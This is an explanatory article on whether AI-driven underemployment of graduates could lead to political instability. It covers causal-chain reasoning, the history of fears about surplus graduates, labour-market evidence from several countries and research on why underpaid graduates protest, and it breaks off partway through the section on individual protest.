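# Forecasting Political Instability from AI-Driven Underemployment of Graduates

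## What is being forecast: underemployed graduates and political instability

Graduate underemployment means working in a job that does not typically require one's degree. Political instability is a looser term, covering anything from mass protest to civil war. Some commentators now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over work that graduates trained for, and that those left without it will turn against the political order. In a typical version, published in UnHerd, AI threatens jobs in finance, accounting, law and coding in Western countries that already suffer from "elite overproduction". Peter Turchin, who models the rise and decline of societies, uses this term for having more people seeking elite positions than there are positions. According to the UnHerd commentary, young women, who make up almost two thirds of humanities graduates, then grow more radical as their prospects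 shrink.

The worry that underemployed graduates will cause political instability is much older than AI. Most of the research on it concerns countries that are poorer, younger and less democratic than those where AI now affects graduate hiring most visibly, so applying its findings to AI-driven underemployment requires care.

### A chain of four links

The forecast is a causal chain with four steps. AI reduces the number of graduate jobs. Graduates who cannot get the work they trained for feel cheated. Some of them mobilise by marching, striking or taking up arms. Governments then fall, or violence follows.

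Any of these can fail while the others hold. Employers may cut junior posts in one field while graduates find comparable work in another. A graduate may resent her job and look for a better one without blaming the government. *Overeducation*, an older review of the research, offers some evidence for this. It reports that men with at least four years more schooling than was normal for their job were less satisfied with the job and more likely to be looking for another, but were no more politically alienated than other men and no more inclined to support left-wing causes. Even a very large march may not weaken a government's hold on power.

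In an invented example for one country over ten years, there is an 80% chance that AI removes a large share of graduate jobs. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that resentment becomes widespread. Given widespread resentment, there is a 50% chance of sustained mobilisation, and given that mobilisation, a 20% chance that the government falls or serious violence breaks out. None of these estimates seems cautious, but the chance of all four events happening is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.048, or slightly less than one in twenty. Even if each step had a 70% chance, the total would be only 24%.

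Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives the probability of the whole chain only if each one assumes that the earlier links have held. Multiplying unconditional probabilities treats the links as independent, which they probably are not. A recession, for example, can cut graduate hiring and discredit a government in the same year, so the probability of the whole chain may be higher than that product.

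Governments also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with graduates. Suppose the chance of a fall or serious violence is 20% with a graduate movement and 10% without one. On the numbers above, a movement forms 24% of the time, so the overall chance is 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.10, or 12.4%. AI has added 2.4 percentage points. If the government did fall, the odds would still be about three to two that no graduate movement had existed, so the fall would be weak evidence that the forecast was right.

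### Four ways a degree can disappoint

The phrase "graduates without good jobs" covers several conditions. Suppose Nadia is 24 and has a law degree. If she has no job and is looking for one, she is unemployed. If she manages a shoe shop, she is underemployed, and labour economists such as Davia, in *Determinants of regional Differences in Rates of Overeducation in Europe*, would call her overeducated. If a small firm employs her as a lawyer but pays her far less than people of similar age, sex, family and schooling earn, her job matches her degree but her income does not. Researchers measure this last condition with an income residual, which is a person's income position minus the position predicted from those characteristics. The residual is negative when someone earns less than similar people.

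Or the law firms may have stopped taking trainees, even if established lawyers are prospering. This is blocked entry to a first job, and it can lead to any of the other conditions, since Nadia may wait at home, sell shoes or accept a badly paid job. She may also go back to university, where she would not appear in any of the usual statistics.

Unemployment, underemployment and low pay often occur separately. Underemployment can be more common than unemployment. *Abondance d'éducation peut-elle nuire* (Alcouffe and Plassard, 2013), a history of economists' ideas about too much education, cites interwar estimates that 10% of engineers were out of work even before the crash of 1929, while 50% held jobs below their qualifications. Underemployment can also rise while graduates' relative pay improves. The Wilson Quarterly's *Overqualified Workers* summarises a 1999 article by the economists Jerry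 Gray and Richard Chapman on this puzzle in the United States, where graduates' earnings had risen sharply relative to those of less educated workers while more and more graduates worked as sales clerks.

American economists in the 1970s disagreed over whether graduates faced blocked entry or a general surplus. Richard Freeman argued in *The Overeducated American* that returns to college had fallen so far since 1970 that further investment in it would barely pay. Smith and Welch (1978), in a review of the book also titled *The overeducated American*, re-examined the wage and employment data and found crowding among new entrants, as unusually large cohorts reached the labour market together. Crowding caused by large cohorts can ease when smaller ones follow, but crowding caused by a permanent cut in junior posts would not ease by itself.

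A growing number of graduates doesn't prove that underemployment is growing either, because underemployment grows only if demand for graduates lags behind supply. Davia notes that the rise in schooling across the advanced industrial societies coincided with dramatic growth in demand for highly educated workers. AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI systems can do or speed up, is a similarly indirect sign. Even if legal work is highly exposed, Nadia could be in any of the four conditions or in none of them.

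### Six kinds of political outcome

Political instability also covers several distinct outcomes. Peaceful protest includes demonstrations, boycotts and most strikes. A riot is crowd violence, usually brief and without lasting organisation. Terrorism is violence, often by a small group, meant to frighten a wider public. An insurgency is a sustained armed rebellion against the state, and it becomes a civil war when the fighting grows large enough. Incumbent turnover is a change in a country's chief executive, by election or otherwise. Regime change is a change in the rules by which rulers are chosen. Turnover can happen without regime change, as when voters remove a prime minister, and a president who abolishes elections and stays in office changes the regime without turnover.

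A cause of one form of instability may be irrelevant to another, because they require different numbers of people and different levels of commitment. A demonstration needs thousands of people for an afternoon, while a terrorist cell can operate with a dozen. An insurgency needs fighters who will give up wages, a career and perhaps their lives, which economists call the opportunity cost of rebellion. Mild resentment among half a million graduates could therefore produce mass demonstrations in the capital but almost no insurgents.

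Cross-national data fit this reasoning. *Students and Sociopolitical Destabilization* found that a larger share of students in the population was associated with more mass unrest, especially non-violent unrest, but had no statistically significant correlation with political assassinations or with major terrorist and guerrilla attacks. Campante and Chor (2014), in *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, used survey data from 84 countries and territories and found that educated people who earned less than their characteristics predicted were more likely to join demonstrations, strikes and occupations, but no more likely to sign petitions or discuss politics. Both results are correlations, and neither isolates underemployment in the sense used here, because the first study counts students and the second measures income.

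The choice of outcome also affects how impressive a forecast is. In a democracy that votes every four or five years, a prediction that the government will fall within a decade is quite likely to come true regardless of AI's effects, whereas predicting a civil war there would be an extraordinary claim.

### Two centuries of surplus graduates

Fear of graduates who cannot find suitable posts goes back at least to the seventeenth century. Alcouffe and Plassard quote the historian Mark Curtis, who blamed the English universities of that turbulent period for preparing too many men for too few places, which he thought more dangerous than any subversive doctrine they taught. German writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries developed a theory of intellectual overproduction. They were preoccupied with a shortage of labourers and soldiers, which suggests that public order was only part of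 their concern.

By the nineteenth century the fear was explicitly about revolution. The Comte de Rambuteau warned Louis Philippe, who ruled France from 1830 until the revolution of 1848, against "the doctors without patients, the architects without buildings, the journalists without journals", in a passage that Zeteo's *Fifty thousand spiders in a pot* (2014) reprints. Rambuteau wrote that such people had found no seat at the banquet and would overturn the table to get at the plates. In 1884 Bismarck, the German chancellor, traced Russian nihilism to an oversupply of the half-educated. He was asking for an extension of the laws against socialists at the time, and the argument supported his request.

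The historian Lenore O'Boyle brought the subject into modern scholarship with a 1970 article, "The Problem of an Excess of Educated Men in Western Europe, 1800–1850". *Problems in the History of Higher Education*, a 1977 review article, suggests in a note that the excess may have been limited to Germany.

Germany has good figures on graduate surpluses, but they only loosely fit the theory that surplus graduates drive revolutions. *Enrollment Expansion and Academic Overcrowding in Germany* (Titze, 1982) identifies four periods of surplus since the eighteenth century. The one before the revolutions of 1848 began in the mid-1820s. The surplus of lawyers ended by the mid-1830s, more than a decade before the revolutions, though many who had lived through the shortage of posts were still in mid-career in 1848. The surplus of Protestant clergy lasted through the 1840s, which fits the theory better.

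The other three periods are also hard to interpret. A surplus between 1780 and the early 1800s preceded the Prussian collapse of 1806, but Napoleon's army caused that collapse. The surplus of the 1880s and 1890s affected thousands of people and almost every learned profession, yet the German Empire lasted two more decades, until it was defeated in war. In the 1920s and early 1930s the surplus rose into the tens of thousands and the Nazis took power, amid mass unemployment among workers of all kinds. Two of the four surpluses came shortly before or during a domestic upheaval, and in neither case can we separate the graduates' role from the other problems of the time.

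In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed a slower and less direct route to instability. The Floating Library's *College and employability* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he argues that graduates who fail to find satisfactory work drift into occupations with loosely defined standards and add to the number of intellectuals. Their discontent turns into resentment, which leads them to criticize society. In this account, the damage comes through ideas and may take a generation, so a forecaster counting demonstrations would miss it.

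The version that later researchers cite most is that of the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). Huntington wrote about states in the middle of modernising. Schools, cities and newspapers raise what people want faster than the economy can supply it, and three ratios describe what follows:

- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
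- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation here means the change in attitudes and expectations that comes with literacy, schooling, mass media and city life. The ratios are a conceptual guide, since most of their terms have no natural units. Frustrated people turn to politics when they have few other ways to get ahead, and their political activity becomes disorder when parties and other institutions are too weak to handle it.

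Huntington held that the more educated the discontented person, the more extreme the result: university graduates prepare revolutions, secondary and technical school graduates plan coups, and those who leave after primary school cause frequent but less significant trouble. The evidence for this ranking is thin. The best-known statistics in the passage concern primary schools. Across 66 nations, the share of children in primary school had a correlation of −0.84 with the frequency of revolution, and across 70 nations, the rate of change in enrolment had a correlation of 0.61 with instability. For higher education, Huntington relied on cases, chiefly South Korea, where by one estimate law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates in 1960 as the field could absorb, and where students were the main source of the unrest that followed.

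Huntington's gap usually opens because aspirations rise, whereas AI would open it by lowering what graduates can get, though Huntington did allow that a decline in expectations may have similar results. Rich democracies also tend to have more ways to get ahead and stronger institutions, the denominators of the second and third ratios, so the same frustration should produce less disorder there. A thesis by Elizabeth Ann Kelley tested the model on 27 European societies, and the correlations did not show the patterns Huntington had predicted.

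### How to score a forecast

Discontented graduates might serve as a warning of political instability even if they don't cause it. Forecasters judge warning signs with four measures, which can be illustrated with another analysis that Huntington cites. It sorted 62 countries by the ratio of wants formed to wants satisfied, and classed 36 as frustrated and 26 as satisfied. Of the frustrated countries, 34 were politically unstable, compared with six of the satisfied ones.

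The base rate is the share of all countries in the sample that experienced instability, here 40 out of 62, or 65%. A forecaster who used no indicators and predicted instability everywhere would have been right in about two-thirds of countries.

Recall is the share of unstable countries that the indicator flags. The frustration indicator flagged 34 of the 40 unstable countries, a recall of 85%. Precision is the share of flagged countries that were unstable. The indicator flagged 36 countries, and 34 of them were unstable, a precision of 94%.

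These figures are strong, but they describe the past, and instability was very common in that sample. An equally good indicator would be much less precise at forecasting a rare event. If uprisings occurred in 20 of 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), an indicator with 85% recall would catch 17 of them. The original indicator also raised false alarms for two of the 22 stable countries, or about 9%. At that rate, there would be about 89 false alarms in the 980 country-years without an uprising. Only 17 of the 106 alarms would be correct, so precision would fall from 94% to 16% even though the indicator was no worse than before.

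The fourth measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random case with the event than to a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two countries that later had uprisings, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that stayed calm. Of the six possible pairs of one country from each group, the model orders five correctly. The exception is the pair in which the calm country scored 0.6 and the other scored 0.4. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

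AUC does not depend on the base rate. The frustration indicator's AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.88 in both the sample of 62 countries and the 1,000 country-years. A model can therefore have an AUC near 0.9 and still raise five false alarms for every correct one.

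## How far AI has reduced job prospects for graduates

AI's effect on graduate jobs, the first step in the forecast, is easiest to examine in the United States, where the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes figures on recent graduates going back to 1990. The figures cover people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Those with jobs count as underemployed if their occupation doesn't typically require a degree, based on a Department of Labor survey. In June 2026, about 42% of recent graduates with jobs were underemployed. The unemployment rate was 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, recent graduates' unemployment fell to 5.2%, its lowest level in more than a year, while underemployment edged up to 42.5%.

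### Steady underemployment, reversed unemployment

*42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need a degree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses the underemployment rate alongside protests by young people from Kathmandu to Paris. The rate was already 43.4% in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has risen only slightly over the last three years, according to *Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. The New York Fed cautions that underemployed graduates are not necessarily in low-paid or unskilled work.

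Unemployment has changed much more, at least relative to other workers. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, subtracts the unemployment rate for all workers from the rate for recent graduates. For decades the result was negative, and graduates' advantage was largest in bad times. In mid-2010, about 7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with close to 10% of the whole workforce. The difference rose above zero in February 2019, and its 12-month average has stayed positive since. By early 2026, the rate was 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% for all workers, the highest difference on record. Recent graduates were still better off than young workers without a degree, whose unemployment rate was 7.2%.

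Poleg's *Recent Graduate Underemployment* explains that unemployment and underemployment can diverge because the underemployment rate covers only graduates who have jobs. Suppose that 5 of 100 recent graduates are unemployed and 40 of the other 95 are underemployed, an underemployment rate of 42%. If five people lose graduate jobs and take shop work, the rate rises to 45 out of 95, or 47%. If the same five find no work, it rises only to 40 out of 90, or 44%, while unemployment doubles. If five shop workers lose their jobs instead, underemployment falls to 39%. Prospects can therefore worsen while the underemployment rate stays flat, but a flat rate is still evidence against the idea that AI has already pushed large numbers of graduates into jobs beneath their qualifications.

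Graduates lost their advantage almost four years before ChatGPT appeared, so generative AI cannot have started the reversal, though it may have widened the gap since.

### Comparing young and older workers

National unemployment rates mix many influences, so economists look for a pattern that AI would produce and most other shocks would not. If AI does the work that firms used to give beginners, employment should fall among young workers in exposed occupations, relative both to young workers elsewhere and to older workers in the same occupations. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, write this as a triple difference:

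R = (log E<sub>young, exposed</sub> − log E<sub>young, other</sub>) − (log E<sub>older, exposed</sub> − log E<sub>older, other</sub>)

E is the number of people employed, and the estimate is the change in R over time. In an invented example, young people's employment falls from 100 to 90 in exposed occupations and rises from 100 to 110 in others, while older workers' employment rises from 100 to 108 in both. The older workers' changes cancel out, so R changes by log(90/110), or −0.20. After adjusting for the pattern among older workers, young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen about 18% relative to their employment in other occupations.

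If employers cut back on all young workers by the same proportion, both young terms fall equally and R does not change. R also stays the same if an exposed occupation shrinks by the same proportion at every age. The method cannot remove a shock that specifically hits beginners in exposed occupations. Software development, for example, is highly exposed to AI and easy to do from home. If firms with remote staff prefer experienced developers, the result looks like the effect of AI.

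### The 19% shortfall in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give the best-known estimate in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, an update of their August 2025 paper. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million American workers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They rank occupations by AI exposure and divide them into quintiles.

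Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data through July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed quintile, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

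The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, both in exposed occupations and elsewhere. This is the blocked entry described earlier, in which the law firm never hires Nadia. Base pay hardly changed, which suggests that the damage would show up in job searches well before it affected the earnings of employed graduates.

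Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on requests to Anthropic's model Claude to check whether it matters if people hand tasks over to AI or use it as an aid. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in the share of requests that hand tasks over, and the effect was steadily smaller for older workers. There was no such decline where people mainly used AI as an aid. This is some of the better evidence for an AI effect, since there is no obvious reason interest rates would produce the same pattern.

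The evidence is weaker for graduates than for young workers in general. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment has fallen overall, with little difference between those more and less exposed to AI. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, the most exposed occupations have shrunk and the least exposed have grown. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated employment shortfall in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed halves from 18 percentage points to 9. They interpret the two numbers as a range. The adjustment would hide part of AI's effect if generative AI is best at reproducing what universities teach, but the smaller number would be closer to the truth if something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, is hurting educated young workers.

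ADP's clients are also not typical of the economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration.

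Government records on employers do show a decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within states and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of fewer hires. Together, these sources make it likely that young Americans now find exposed jobs harder to enter, but the size of the change and how much of it falls on graduates are quite uncertain.

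### Employers that adopted AI and employers that did not

An exposure score estimates what AI could do, but many employers in exposed fields may not use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard therefore surveyed workers about their actual use of AI. The survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after chatbots arrived.

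Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Denmark has the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did, even when they also paid for the tools and trained staff. If AI were causing the decline, it should be steeper at the workplaces that encouraged its use.

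The comparison between employers that adopt AI and those that don't is the strongest evidence against the AI explanation, though it has gaps. Employers choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may be growing for other reasons. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers, and neither effect would appear in the comparison. The data end in December 2024, before the more capable agents of 2026. Meng and Chen cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring inside adopting firms. That study infers adoption from job advertisements that mention AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt how well such advertisements reflect actual use.

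Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's. They compared it with earlier summers because new graduates look for work in summer, when the rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in other months. Unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Official unemployment leaves out graduates who want a job but aren't actively searching. Including them added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

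That can be compatible with a 19% shortfall because the two studies measure different things. A graduate who cannot get a software job and becomes a teacher is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's comparison years, 2022 to 2025, may also already include some of AI's effect. Still, their result makes a sudden collapse in 2026 unlikely.

### Interest rates, remote work and the supply of graduates

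Similar gaps opened before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen applied the same exposure measure to government employment records from three periods and found a recent triple difference of −0.178, close to the figures for the downturns that began in 2001 (−0.168) and 2008 (−0.193). Young people in office occupations may be the first to suffer when firms stop hiring. However, the recent gap opened without a recession. In the two earlier downturns, employment in exposed industries also fell for older workers, whereas the recent estimate for older workers is slightly positive, though imprecise.

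Higher interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation for weaker graduate hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations falling between the rate rises and ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet also question whether AI is eliminating entry-level jobs, though Google sells AI. Tucker estimates that interest rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment. In the payroll data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure uses shocks from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may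 fit office work poorly.

Post-pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations. In 2020, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it has since fallen about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, leaving 17 that over-hiring can't explain. An analysis on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found that job advertisements for more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before 2022 and that the gap stabilised after 2023. Gradual displacement by AI should have kept widening the gap.

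On the same blog, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, argue that managers find it harder to train beginners remotely and so prefer experienced staff. They compared occupations that can be done from home with those that can't. In the first group, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while older workers' unemployment fell slightly. They roughly estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Remote work explains less in the payroll data, where adjusting for it reduces the shortfall from 18 points to 15. The comparison of occupations also ends in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the widening since then.

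Others blame a general slowdown in hiring. EPI notes that employers in all industries are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs, which is hardest on people who do not yet have one. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve summary, similarly finds that fewer people are moving straight into exposed occupations from outside the workforce. CIO Dive reports an estimate by the economists Rodgers and Kassens that rising demand for AI skills accounts for about a third of the increase in unemployment at ages 18 to 24. In their account, AI makes it harder for beginners to get hired by raising skill requirements, rather than by doing their jobs.

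The last possible explanation is the growing number of graduates. NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds* quotes researchers from Oxford Economics, a consultancy, who blame a shift in technology hiring at a time of strong growth in the labour supply. Computer science degrees, for instance, more than doubled while openings shrank. But a growing supply cannot by itself explain why firms employ 11% fewer young people in exposed occupations, so demand must have fallen too.

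These estimates cannot be added up, because they refer to different age groups and outcomes, and because the same few occupations tend to be remote, sensitive to the business cycle and exposed to AI. Remote work (64%), demand for AI skills (a third) and interest rates (up to a quarter) would together explain about 120% of the problem. It is reasonable to think that AI accounts for some of the shortfall and that its share has grown since 2022, but nobody yet knows how large that share is.

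Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, reports that many graduates blame AI for their poor job prospects, while economists remain unsure. The graduates' view matters for forecasting political instability because people act on what they believe took their job, even if they are mistaken.

### China, India and Indonesia

The American studies cover a country with about 4% unemployment. Other countries have far more young people out of work, and in most of them this was true before AI could have contributed.

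China expected 12.7 million new graduates in 2026, and 14.9% of people aged 16 to 24 in its cities were unemployed that June. The rate had reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, after which the statistics bureau began a new series that excludes students. The current rate covers young people with any level of schooling and does not separate occupations exposed to AI from others, so it cannot be used to measure how much of this unemployment is due to AI. Slow growth, a long property slump and larger graduating classes are enough to explain a high rate.

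India's problem is more specific to graduates. The International Labour Organization's *India Employment Report 2024* put unemployment among young graduates at 29.1% in 2022, against 3.4% among young people who could not read or write. Generative AI had barely reached the labour market by then. India is more vulnerable to AI than its average job would suggest, because its software and outsourcing firms recruit engineering graduates for coding and customer support, which are among the most exposed kinds of work. A hiring freeze at these firms would affect a small but ambitious part of the workforce.

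Indonesia's statistics agency reported an unemployment rate of about 16% among people aged 15 to 24 in February 2025. The rate was about 6% among university graduates of all ages, compared with 8% among people from vocational secondary schools. Youth unemployment in Indonesia therefore largely affects people without degrees, who are less likely to compete with AI for office work.

AI's share of unemployment in all three countries remains unknown. The American method needs several years of employment data by age and detailed occupation, which headline unemployment rates don't provide. Those rates were already high, so a forecaster who attributes all of the unemployment to AI will overstate its effect. Looking only at the total may also hide a sharp fall in employment in a few professions.

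### Forecasts of rapid displacement

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most alarming forecast. In 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Bill Gates has expressed similar concern for young people. By contrast, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now than has happened. Fairlie and Wu, who collect these remarks, found that the spike in unemployment Fink worried about did not occur among new graduates in the summer of 2026.

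Economists have usually expected smaller effects. Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2025 that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or under 0.7% in total. Commercial interest does not fully explain the differences between forecasts, since Amodei, Altman and Huang all profit from AI and disagree with one another. US unemployment was 4.1% in June 2026 and would have to more than double by 2030 to reach even the lower end of Amodei's range.

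The technology has changed most since these forecasts. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on real freelance projects. The best agent produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model. A rise of that size in 13 months makes it unwise to extrapolate from the small effects of 2023 and 2024, when most workers were using chatbots to draft text and answer questions.

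AI agents that can complete freelance projects are still some way from replacing junior staff. Freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end, whereas a junior analyst also has to find out what a client wants, deal with colleagues and answer for mistakes. An agent that fails on nearly six projects in ten needs someone to check its work, and people usually learn to do that as juniors. Firms that stop hiring beginners could therefore run short of experienced staff within a few years. Graduates' prospects will depend as much on whether firms foresee this and keep recruiting as on the next improvement in the models.

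## What individual graduates do when their jobs disappoint them

Graduates who cannot get the work they trained for can protest, vote for a radical party, lose interest in politics, move abroad or keep looking for a better job. A forecast of political instability depends on how many protest, and on whether their disappointment is the reason.

### Three reasons why underpaid graduates might protest

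Suppose Nadia, the law graduate who manages a shoe shop, goes to more demonstrations than her former classmates who became lawyers. There are three main explanations for the difference.

The first explanation is grievance. Its best-known version, in the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970), is based on relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they get. In this account, Nadia believes her degree entitled her to a legal career, blames the government because she doesn't have one, and marches because she is angry. If this explanation is right, her anger should also lead her to do easier things, such as signing petitions.

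The second is opportunity cost, which applies to protest as well as to rebellion. A trainee lawyer who misses work for a march risks a promising career, while a shop manager has less to lose. Nadia may have disliked the government for years, and her poor job only means she has less to lose by acting on that dislike. If this explanation is right, low pay should matter most for activities that take a lot of time, and unemployed people, who have the most free time, should protest more than people with jobs.

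The third is self-selection. Nadia may have been an activist before university, studied law for political reasons and turned down well-paid commercial work. Her politics would then explain both her low income and her marching. If so, thousands of graduates who were never activists could lose their jobs to AI without becoming protesters.

The grievance and opportunity-cost explanations both imply that AI-driven underemployment would increase protest, but they differ on how long the increase would last. Graduates who learned to expect less would have less of a grievance, but they would still give up little by protesting.

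### Income shortfalls and protest in 84 countries

The largest test of these ideas at the level of individuals is Campante and Chor's study of the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their attitudes and political activity. Their sample has over 190,000 people, mostly interviewed between 1994 and 2008. Respondents were asked separately about lawful demonstrations, boycotts, unofficial strikes and occupations of buildings, and said whether they would never take part (scored 0), might do so (1) or had done so (2). Campante and Chor combined the four answers into one protest index, which is available for about 96,000 people in 60 countries.

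They first calculated each person's income residual. The survey records income only as a decile, or tenth, of the country's income distribution. For each of eight levels of education, they ran a separate regression that predicts a person's decile from sex, age group, marital status, number of children, country and survey year. The regression gives a probability for each decile. Suppose someone with Nadia's characteristics has a 30% chance of being in the fifth decile, a 40% chance of being in the sixth and a 30% chance of being in the seventh. Her expected decile is 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6. If she is actually in the fourth, her residual is 4 − 6 = −2, about one standard deviation (1.967 deciles in the survey).

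They then used the residual to explain protest:

protest = β<sub>1</sub> × education + β<sub>2</sub> × (education × residual) + β<sub>3</sub> × residual + β<sub>4</sub> × income decile + personal characteristics + country and survey

Education runs from 1, for people who did not finish primary school, to 8, for people with a university degree. The most important coefficient is β<sub>2</sub>, which is negative if protest rises more with education among people who earn less than expected than among people who earn more. Campante and Chor's estimate was negative and statistically significant for all four kinds of protest, but indistinguishable from zero for petitions and political discussion.

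The effects are easiest to compare as shares of the protest index's standard deviation, which is 1.492:

- **Education alone:** moving from the lowest to the highest level raises the index by 0.0678 × 7 = 0.475, or about a third of a standard deviation.
- **An income shortfall, baseline:** a shortfall of one standard deviation widens the protest gap between the most and least educated by −0.0051 × 7 × (−1.967) = 0.070, or about 5% of a standard deviation.
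- **An income shortfall, fuller controls:** the gap widens by −0.0215 × 7 × (−1.967) = 0.296, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. This version also lets the effect of education vary with income and between surveys.

The paper prints the last two products as negative because it omits the minus sign on the shortfall. An income shortfall is a negative residual, so multiplying it by a negative coefficient gives an increase in protest among educated people relative to others.

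The protest gap between graduates and the least educated can widen after a pay cut even if graduates protest little more than before. If Nadia's income falls by 1.967 deciles, her residual falls too. In the baseline regression, a lower residual goes with more protest and a lower income decile with less. Adding up the printed coefficients gives a rise of only 0.016 in her protest index, about 1% of a standard deviation. The same loss lowers the index by 0.054 for someone who did not finish primary school, so most of the widening comes from the least educated protesting less when they are poorer. This split is uncertain because the separate coefficients on the residual and the income decile are imprecise.

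The larger estimate comes from the version with fuller controls, which compares people who have the same income but different predicted incomes. It suggests that falling short of expectations matters beyond being poor. But an AI shock would change actual incomes, so this estimate does not show what a pay cut would do either.

The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Campante and Chor shuffled the residuals among people in the same survey 500 times and reran the regressions. Only 1.8% to 3.4% of the shuffled versions gave a significant negative coefficient, and it was always smaller than the real one. The results were similar in more and less democratic countries, which is some reason to think they apply to rich democracies.

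However, the residual compares a person's income with that of others with the same education in the same country. If AI cut every graduate's income by the same amount, predicted incomes would fall too and the residuals would barely change. The study is therefore more informative about graduates who do worse than their peers than about a generation of graduates who do worse than their parents.

### Which explanation fits best

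To test whether grievance against the government explained the link between income shortfalls and protest, Campante and Chor added people's confidence in their government to the regression. If it did, β<sub>2</sub> should have moved towards zero, but it hardly changed, from −0.0215 to −0.0203. Using satisfaction with the people in office or with household finances instead made little difference. But none of these questions measures the gap that Gurr described. Nadia may feel cheated by her university or by law firms and still have confidence in the government. Campante and Chor conclude only that grievance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

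The opportunity-cost argument uses a model in which a person divides a fixed amount of time and skill, H, between work, h, and politics, x, so that h + x = H. Education raises H. The person chooses the split at which a little more work and a little more politics are worth the same. If work starts to pay less, the person shifts some time and skill to politics, and graduates have more to shift.

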